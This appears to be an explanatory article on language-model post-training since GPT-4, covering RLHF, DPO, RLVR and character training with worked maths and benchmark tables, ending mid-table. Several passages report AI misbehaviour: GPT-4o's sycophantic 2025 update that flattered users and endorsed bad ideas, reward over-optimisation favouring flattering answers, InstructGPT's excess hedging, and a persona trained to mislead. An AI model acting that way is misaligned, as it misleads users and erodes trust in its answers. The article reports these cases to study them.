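# Simple training improvements in language models since GPT-4: RLHF, character training and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

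## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes answers by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. Developers first fit the network to a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. They then turn the result into a usable product through further work called post-training.

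When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it beat earlier language models on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Later models score much higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found both dramatic.

People often attribute most of the improvement in language models since GPT-4 to post-training, and they usually name three methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Character training gives it chosen traits, values and manners. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model tasks, such as mathematics problems, and rewards it when its answer passes a program's check or matches a known answer. The strong form of the claim is that a few simple methods like these produced most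 of the benchmark gains and were easy to find.

### Who has said it

Senior people at AI labs have made parts of this claim. In Dwarkesh Patel's May 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel noted that the then-current GPT-4 scored about a hundred Elo points higher than the original release, and asked whether post-training explained the difference. Schulman, who then led OpenAI's post-training team, replied that "most of that is post-training". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said much the same about Claude 3.6 and 3.7. The researcher Nathan Lambert quotes him in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, and adds that the leading labs had been describing most of their recent models this way.

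The researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes most of the progress in 2025 to RLVR. Simon Willison (2025), in *2025*, a review of the year in language models, quotes him as saying that it came from labs "chewing through the overhang of this new stage". Karpathy says the models stayed about the same size while the reinforcement learning runs grew much longer. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, give OpenAI as the clearest example. They write that for 18 months the company built its flagship models on a single base model, GPT-4o, and drew all its gains from post-training.

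Each of these statements is narrower than the strong claim. Elo ratings come from voters' head-to-head comparisons of models' answers, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of them. The ratings measure which answers voters like, and only loosely what a model can solve. Amodei was talking about two releases, and Karpathy was talking about one year. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google also gained a lot from larger pretraining runs, and GPT-4o is a newer base model than GPT-4. None of the four statements mentions character training.

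None of them says the methods were easy to find, either. Schulman came closest when he recalled that "pretty straightforward methods" had reduced blatant hallucination a good deal. But when he broke down the hundred points, he credited a combination of better data, more data, repeated rounds of deploying a model and collecting new feedback, and changes in what annotators were asked for.

### How developers make a model

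Pretraining teaches a network to imitate text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. The result is a base model, which Schulman describes as able to take on any persona and generate any kind of page found on the web. This range makes it awkward to use. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

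Many developers now add mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but switches to selected and often synthetic text, such as worked reasoning. This stage overlaps with post-training. Kourabi and Patel report that labs use logs of earlier reinforcement learning runs as mid-training data, so a base model can have gains that reinforcement learning first produced.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three optimisation methods for post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers; RLHF and its relatives; and RLVR. Character training is not on the list because it is a goal, which developers pursue with the same fine-tuning and preference methods. This overlap is one reason the contribution of character training is hard to isolate.

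The difference between imitation and reinforcement learning is small on paper. In SFT a developer supplies a question *q* and a good answer *a*, and training adjusts the network to raise log p(*a* | *q*), the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer. Reinforcement learning supplies no answer. The model writes its own attempt, a scorer returns a reward *r*, and training tries to raise the average reward over the attempts the model tends to make. The textbook procedure, the policy gradient, shifts the network's parameters in proportion to

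*r* × ∇ log p(*a* | *q*),

where *a* is now the model's own attempt and ∇ marks the direction that makes it more probable. So the model imitates itself, weighted by score. Developers usually subtract the average reward from *r*, and then better-than-average attempts become more likely and the rest less so.

When a model trains on its own attempts, the developer only has to recognise a good answer, not know in detail what it looks like beforehand. The model also doesn't have to match human-written answers, which Schulman said it has trouble fitting exactly even when they are excellent. He added that a developer who avoided reinforcement learning would still need several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs. Karpathy similarly says that nobody can write down in advance the chain of reasoning steps that suits a particular network, so the network has to find it by trial.

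The other consequence is that reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is zero and there is nothing to reinforce, so pretraining has to produce a model that sometimes succeeds. A gain that appears during reinforcement learning may therefore have been possible only because the base model was better, and credit for it can't be divided neatly between the two stages.

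### GPT-4 as the starting line

Up to GPT-4, the one obvious source of progress in language models was larger-scale pretraining. Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of 1,000,000 between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that much of its progress came from doing more or less the same thing at larger scale. Since then, OpenAI has scaled up pretraining by about another factor of ten, with GPT-4.5.

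OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that accepted text and images and scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It answered 86.4% of questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. But it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode, rated below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests, and scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition. A program can check the answers to these programming and mathematics problems, which reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires.

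OpenAI had already applied RLHF to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It had published InstructGPT a year earlier, in March 2022, and that model's three-step recipe became the standard: imitate demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, and optimise against that reward model. According to Schulman, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and its first fine-tuned versions used the same set of tools. RLHF is therefore part of the baseline, and whatever it added after GPT-4's release came from refining it. If the strong claim includes RLHF, it has to be about that refinement. RLVR belongs more clearly to the period since GPT-4, because the first prominent model built on it, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024.

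OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF and found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The company attributed the exam results mainly to pretraining. This is evidence against crediting RLHF with benchmark scores, though it covers only one model and one kind of test.

### Measuring a method in units of compute

Raw scores are not enough to judge how much a method contributed, because ten extra points on a mathematics test are not equivalent to ten on a reading test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common measure called the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement without the method.

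1. Train a model with compute C, without the method, and record its score.
2. Train with the same C, apply the method, and record the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the method would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

Each run has to spend its compute as well as possible, since a badly trained baseline would flatter the method.

Suppose a base model trained with 1 unit of compute scores 40% on a test, and post-training raises its score to 55%. If base models trained with 2, 5 and 10 units score 46%, 55% and 61%, the compute-equivalent gain from post-training is 5, because a base model needs five times the compute to reach the same score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes Amodei expressing the same idea in dollars. In his example, a twofold "compute multiplier" lets a developer reach 40% on a coding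 task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Epoch AI calls the product of the multiplier and actual compute "effective compute", and uses "software progress" for the fall over time in the compute that a given capability requires.

The number applies to only one benchmark. A gain of 5 there does not make the method as useful overall as a training run five times larger, which would bring broader benefits. For example, Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's gain was more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many standard language benchmarks. They took scores from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and often could give only a lower bound.

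The measure is even less suited to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates their gain at roughly tenfold on some mathematics and science tests, but part of that comes from the extra computation they use for each answer, which a ratio of training compute leaves out. When the gain is very large, C′ may also describe a training run that nobody could carry out because there isn't enough text to train on.

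### Does RLVR count as efficiency?

That difficulty underlies an exchange in February 2026 between Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and a reader of the post. Byrnes sorted progress in language models into five categories: improvements to the core learning algorithm, techniques for handling long inputs, engineering optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and a remainder "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Byrnes put RLHF and RLVR in the remainder, along with image input and tools, but did not doubt that they mattered. In the post, Byrnes, who disclaims any expertise in training these models, was challenging the idea that training efficiency improves exponentially, and thought RLHF and RLVR were not directly relevant to it.

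In the comments, the reader objected that these methods are efficiency gains in the ordinary sense. A small model trained with SFT, RLHF and RLVR can match a larger base model, so one can ask how much compute the training saved. The reader also doubted that anyone could separate methods from data here, because checkable problems can't be used for RLVR until someone has invented it.

Byrnes answered that the estimates under discussion measured something else. As Byrnes understood it, Epoch AI's well-known figure was based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Amodei's remarks about multipliers did not seem to cover RLHF or RLVR. The reader accepted the point about Amodei but not the one about perplexity. The reader argued that only pretraining lowers perplexity, so a field that has shifted its effort to reasoning needs to be measured on benchmarks.

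The reader is right that C′/C can be calculated for benchmarks, since Davidson and colleagues did so for InstructGPT. But the reader also said that RLVR made advanced mathematics and agentic tool use possible when they had been far out of reach for models like GPT-4, which counts against using it for those tasks. C′/C exists only if some amount of extra pretraining would have reached the same score. If no amount would have, a multiplier can't express the method's effect, which then seems to belong in Byrnes's remainder bin. Which description fits probably varies from task to task.

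### Three meanings of "low-hanging"

People who call these methods low-hanging fruit may mean they are simple to describe, cheap to run, or quick to discover. The evidence differs for each.

The claim that these methods are simple is easiest to accept if "simple" means simple to describe. In a common version of RLVR for programming, the reward is 1 if the code passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that updating a model according to whether its answer was correct is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* argues that the mechanisms behind both RLHF and reasoning models existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough came from applying them to a new source of data, which was human judgements for RLHF and automatic checkers for reasoning models.

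These methods took little compute at first, but that is no longer true at the largest labs. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training run, and about 0.3% for InstructGPT. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, new post-training techniques let GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5 with less total training compute. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%.

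The strong claim is weakest on whether the improvements were quick to discover. The policy gradient dates from 1992 and GPT-3 from 2020, but o1 did not appear until late 2024, after researchers had spent years trying to improve language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's book, the real innovation was applying the method without damaging the model's general abilities, which a one-line description of the reward leaves out. Copying was much faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model with comparable reasoning ability, in January 2025, four months after o1.

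## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback work, and what did it improve?

RLHF is for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a tactful letter of complaint or choosing what to leave out of a summary. People can still compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, and RLHF uses many of these choices to train a model to score any answer.

InstructGPT's training method is still the one to learn first. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and judge the models' answers.

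### From comparisons to a reward

The first step was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. Some came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors, who wrote a good answer to every prompt.

For the second step, the researchers collected four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked each set. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so ranking produces comparisons much faster than showing people two answers at a time. The researchers then trained a reward model on the comparisons. This was a 6-billion-parameter language model with a new final layer that output a single number instead of a next token.

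The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, connects the comparisons to the numbers. If r(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q, the probability that a person prefers answer a⁺ to answer a⁻ is

σ( r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training makes the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of

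−log σ( r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻) )

over all the pairs, with a⁺ as the answer the contractor preferred. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model puts in the right order by one point, and 1.31 for a pair in the wrong order by one point.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026). A score means nothing on its own, because adding ten to every answer's score leaves all the predicted choices the same.

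The comparisons were also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors who had supplied their training data, and 70% of those made by other contractors.

The third step is reinforcement learning, which used about 31,000 prompts and no further human labels. The model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model, then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

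### What the KL penalty does

A reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones people compared. If training pushes hard enough, the model will drift towards strange answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from its starting point, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀).

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is the model after SFT. The KL divergence is the average of log( p(a | q) / p₀(a | q) ) over the answers that p gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities move apart. β sets how heavily training penalizes it.

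This problem has an exact solution, which I will call p′ below only as a label for the best possible model:

p′(a | q) = p₀(a | q) × exp( r(q, a) / β ) / Z(q).

Z(q) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective gives β log Z(q) − β × KL(p ‖ p′). Training can't change the first term, and the penalty in the second is zero only when p equals p′.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers. The good one starts with a probability of 10% and has a reward of 1, and the bad one starts with a probability of 90% and has a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the good answer's 0.10 by e², which gives 0.74, and leaves the bad answer at 0.90. The good answer's new probability is 0.74 / 1.64, or about 45%. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, and the probability rises to about 86%.

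At β = 0.5, giving the good answer more than 45% of the time adds more penalty than reward. A model that gave it 86% of the time would get a reward of 0.86 and a penalty of 0.79, for a net score of 0.07. The 45% model scores 0.25, and even the untrained model scores 0.10.

The formula multiplies the starting probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. In this idealised form, RLHF changes how often a model produces answers it could already give.

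### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is awkward to run. It needs a separate reward model, and the language model has to keep generating fresh answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both requirements by running the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

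r(q, a) = β log( p′(a | q) / p₀(a | q) ) + β log Z(q).

Z(q) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(q) is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

−log σ( β log[ p(a⁺ | q) / p₀(a⁺ | q) ] − β log[ p(a⁻ | q) / p₀(a⁻ | q) ] ).

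A developer can now train the language model directly on pairs of answers. The two-answer example can be used to check the algebra. At β = 0.5, the good answer's probability rose from 10% to 45%, so its term is 0.5 × log 4.5, or 0.75. The bad answer's probability fell from 90% to 55%, so its term is −0.25. The difference between the two terms is 1, which matches the gap in reward at the start.

In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues used models with at most 6 billion parameters, but Meta later used DPO on much larger ones. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 after finding that it needed less compute than PPO and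 performed better.

DPO is probably the best example of a simple improvement here, since it replaces a complicated procedure with one line of mathematics, but getting a gain from it was harder. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) tested several preference methods on an early model that averaged 55.7 on its tests. Standard DPO lowered the average to 55.2. A variant that adjusts for answer length scored from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on settings such as β and the number of passes through the data. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO, but the researchers had not tuned PPO. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with about 4 hours on one for DPO.

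### InstructGPT: a large gain in preference

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors compared the answers and preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Some of that gap came from GPT-3 not treating the prompt as a request. When the researchers added examples of following instructions to GPT-3's prompt, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

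This training mattered more than model size. Contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences.

Reinforcement learning added a good deal beyond imitation, since the largest InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only gone through SFT. The final training run also took little compute, using 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues gave a lower share of 0.3%.

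Some of what the contractors liked was a real improvement in reliability. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Standard tests of ability showed no comparable gain. RLHF at first lowered scores on several of them, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a decline that the researchers call an "alignment tax". Mixing some pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning reversed much of this decline, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests.

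### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI made a cleaner comparison by testing GPT-4 before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on some individual exams changed more, rising from 58.3% to 71.7% in AP Chemistry and falling from 90.0% to 76.7% in AP Microeconomics. But the microeconomics exam has only 30 questions, so that drop amounts to four answers.

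Every prompt in the test contained worked examples in the right format, which favoured the base model by showing it what the user wanted. OpenAI left out the written-answer questions because its method of sampling those answers probably favours models that follow instructions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks where a model has to infer what the user wants.

RLHF improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version scored much better. A model can have learned that a saying is false and still complete it in the usual way, so RLHF can raise the score by changing the model's behaviour, without teaching it new facts.

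Calibration got worse. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 80% probability, about 80% of them are correct. On a subset of MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. A possible reason, given the formula for the optimum, is that training multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on reward, so the result no longer measures only how likely an answer is to be correct. Some of that information remains, however. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was much better calibrated than its token probabilities.

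Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 look similar on knowledge tests. In its model card, the MMLU score rises from 66.7% for the base model to 69.4% for the Instruct version at 8 billion parameters, and from 85.2% to 87.3% at 405 billion. Those gains come from all of Meta's post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can account for only part of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a check for leaked test questions that looks for exact matches between the post-training data and benchmark prompts, but this would miss a reworded question.

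### Tülu 3: the gain from the preference stage alone

Tülu 3 is more detailed because Lambert and colleagues published scores after each training stage. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the answers in most of the preference data. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred answer in a pair, with a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 271,000 preference pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 334,000.

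| Test | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 70B after SFT | 70B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 development tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (held back) | 32.3 | 33.0 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
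| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 89.0 |

DPO raised the average by about four points at both sizes, but roughly half of that came from one test, AlpacaEval 2. It measures how often a language model judge prefers the model's answer to another model's, which is close to what DPO trains for. The average gain on the other eleven tests is 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger.

Scores on MATH rose by about nine or ten points, but scores on DeepMind Mathematics, a test the researchers did not look at during development, barely changed. The two tests cover different problems, so this doesn't rule out a real gain in ability, but it is hard to call the result a general improvement in mathematics. At 405 billion parameters, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9.

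Results on other held-back tests were better. The 70-billion-parameter model went from 12.2 to 23.0 on BigCodeBench, a programming test, although the smaller model fell from 11.5 to 9.5. Averaged over the held-back tests for five skills, DPO added 2.0 points at the smaller size and 3.4 at the larger. Preference training can evidently raise measured ability somewhat, though some of the gain may be distillation, since the winning answers often came from other models.

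Much of the effort went into the data. Using more unique prompts improved results, but pairing up more answers to the same prompts did not. Training on 383,000 pairs worked about as well as training on 64,000 pairs from the same prompts. Including the model's own answers in the training data also helped.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Over-optimisation happens when training raises the reward model's score at the expense of what people wanted. Suppose the earlier example had a third answer. Before training, the model gives the good answer 10% of the time, with a reward of 1, and the bad answer 89% of the time, with a reward of 0. The other 1% of the time, it gives a flattering but worthless answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 2.

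With β = 0.5, the good answer rises to 34% and the flattering one to 25%. With β = 0.25, the flattering answer rises to 82% and the good one drops back to 15%. The average score more than doubles, even though the share of good answers falls by more than half. The reward model's error was present from the start but did limited harm until the training pressure increased.

InstructGPT hedged a little too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their instructions to contractors, which said to reward humility about what the model knew. The contractors may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to favour them too.

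The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. That May, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

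OpenAI's usual checks had not stopped the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks specifically tested for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the positive results. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer at that moment, and people often enjoy hearing that they are right. A stronger KL penalty would have slowed the change in the model's behaviour, but it would not have corrected a reward that favoured sycophancy.

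### Preference leaderboards

Public leaderboards have the same weakness. Liu, Shi and Sun note that ratings on sites such as Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) are based on the same kind of paired comparison as reward models. A developer who trains on human preferences is therefore training for something very close to what the leaderboard measures. The hundred-point rise that Schulman credited mostly to post-training was in these ratings.

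Voters respond to length and formatting as well as to content. Arena's operators try to correct for this with "style control", which adds differences in length and formatting to the statistical model so that they don't count towards a language model's rating. Automated judges are also affected by style. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated longer, more repetitive summaries more highly than people did unless the prompt also asked about concision.

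A model's preference scores can rise while its other test scores fall, as happened with Nvidia's Nemotron. Nvidia made it by giving Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further preference training. In Lambert and colleagues' tests, its AlpacaEval preference score nearly doubled, from 33.4 to 66.1, while its average on the other eleven tests fell by about five points. Formatting may explain part of that fall, because the researchers attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparison to models that ignored the expected layout or repeated themselves.

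A larger reward model does not necessarily produce a better language model. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), researchers used DPO to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model, and collected human votes on their responses. After adjusting for style, the copy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 1201, while those trained with 20-billion and 340-billion-parameter reward models both scored 1170.

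### RLHF in 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. According to the 2026 text of Lambert's *RLHF Book*, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, with "a smaller bump in capabilities". Developers also use it for safety and to give models traits they choose.

Lambert still argues that post-training changes more than a model's manner. The 2023 paper LIMA had argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and needs only a small set of examples to learn the right format. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model a lot and raise its scores on AlpacaEval or Arena, but says those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. According to Lambert, researchers have repeatedly found that it is hard to get the best performance without RLHF and related methods.

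The preference stage can also make later training easier. When Lambert and colleagues started RLVR from a DPO model and from a weaker SFT model, both reached the same reward on the training problems. The SFT model had to change more to do so, and the DPO model usually did better on the test.

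## What is character training, and does it raise benchmark scores?

Lambert notes in *Lecture 13* of a course on RLHF that character training needs "no new algorithms". In character training, the developer decides what a good answer is by describing the kind of assistant it wants, whereas RLHF takes its preferences from contractors or users. A model then usually judges answers against that description or rewrites them to fit it.

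A model already has plenty of character before character training. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that human-like behaviour is the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. On that view, character training mostly selects one of the many personas the model learned in pretraining.

### Anthropic's method

Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3. It adapted Constitutional AI, its 2022 method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles (the constitution) and also supplies the preference judgements. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the steps:

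1. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person.
2. Claude writes messages that a person might send and that bear on a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself.
3. Claude reads the traits and writes several answers to each message.
4. Claude ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits.
5. Anthropic trains a preference model, which is another name for a reward model, on the rankings and uses it to train Claude.

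People don't compare answers at any point, but they still do a good deal of work. Researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour and adjust the list of traits.

### From a principle to a training pair

One of Claude 3's traits was "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear", and Anthropic wanted the model to be neither overconfident nor underconfident on questions of value. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the long document that now sets out Anthropic's intentions for the model, is more exact. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it counts deliberately vague answers, given to placate someone or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty.

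Suppose in step 2 Claude writes a message from someone who is about to put their savings into a café and asks whether it will work. In step 3 it writes three answers. The first calls the plan wonderful. The second says that every business carries risks and that only the owner can decide. The third says that nobody can know, but that three months' rent is a small reserve, and suggests asking nearby cafés about their quiet season. Claude should rank the third answer first, because it is open about the uncertainty and still gives a clear judgment where one is possible.

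This ranking gives two training pairs in which the third answer wins, and the reward model learns from them as it would from human choices. Human choices might have been worse here, because many people would enjoy the first answer, and users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

Some cases are harder to rank. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues imagine someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily tell them that nothing could have been done, but it can say that hindsight brings a clarity they didn't have at the time. It is hard to write a rule that separates kind emphasis from deception, which is one reason the constitution relies mainly on judgement.

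The other reason is how training generalises. Askell and colleagues believe training a narrow behaviour often changes a model's broader picture of itself. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might also learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), a Bloomberg article, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Lambert explains that early constitutions were training inputs that the finished model's behaviour might not match, while OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, began as a statement of how OpenAI wants the finished model to behave. Outsiders can therefore check where a model falls short of its spec. Lambert thinks the two approaches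 are converging.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a newer Anthropic pipeline that needs no pairs. The researchers divide the constitution into sections and generate scenarios in which a user wants advice on a difficult problem. Claude drafts the user's message, improves it and answers it. Claude is then given the relevant section and rewrites the answer, and the model being trained learns to imitate the rewritten version. The rewrite matters most. Models trained on the full pipeline's data misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, compared with 19% for models trained on data made without the rewrite.

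Claude's candour varies by topic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. We can't tell from these figures how much the training helped, because they include no comparison with a Claude that didn't have it.

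### A public recipe

Anthropic has not released its training code or data. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training* (2025), with 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

Each persona has a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The researchers wrote five prompts for each statement and had a language model add 45 more, for a total of roughly 500 per persona. They also used the prompts from LIMA, an existing dataset.

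The preference step uses DPO and builds its pairs without ranking any answers. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers each prompt. Its answer becomes the preferred one, and the small model's answer to the same prompt, written without the constitution, becomes the rejected one. The training data leaves the constitution out, so the small model has to learn to behave that way unprompted. In the café example, GLM's candid answer would be preferred and Llama's usual answer rejected.

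The model then generates its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, a thousand times each, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is meant to teach the model details of the character that are not in the constitution.

Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the models drop their characters by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts. A separate classifier guessed the persona from each answer. Models given their character only by a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, often returned to the usual helpful-assistant voice. The fine-tuned models kept their characters best on average.

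In a second test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the fine-tuned model continued it. The classifier's score for recognising the right persona, from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for Llama after the preference step alone and 0.95 after further training on the self-reflection data. Qwen's score rose from 0.66 to 0.86 and Gemma's from 0.84 to 0.95.

To find out which traits the models preferred, the researchers also told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it. A judge model then worked out which trait it had chosen. Before training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87, so three quite different models ended up with similar preferences.

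These are good results for persistence, though a classifier can detect sarcasm or rhyme more easily than honesty. Maiya and colleagues warn that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

### What happens to the scores

Public evidence shows little or no benchmark gain from character training. Maiya and colleagues tested three of their personas on five standard benchmarks. The table leaves out one that they deliberately trained to mislead people. "Flourishing" is a candid persona devoted to the good of humanity. The last column is the plain average of the five scores.

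| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama, flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 | 58.7 |
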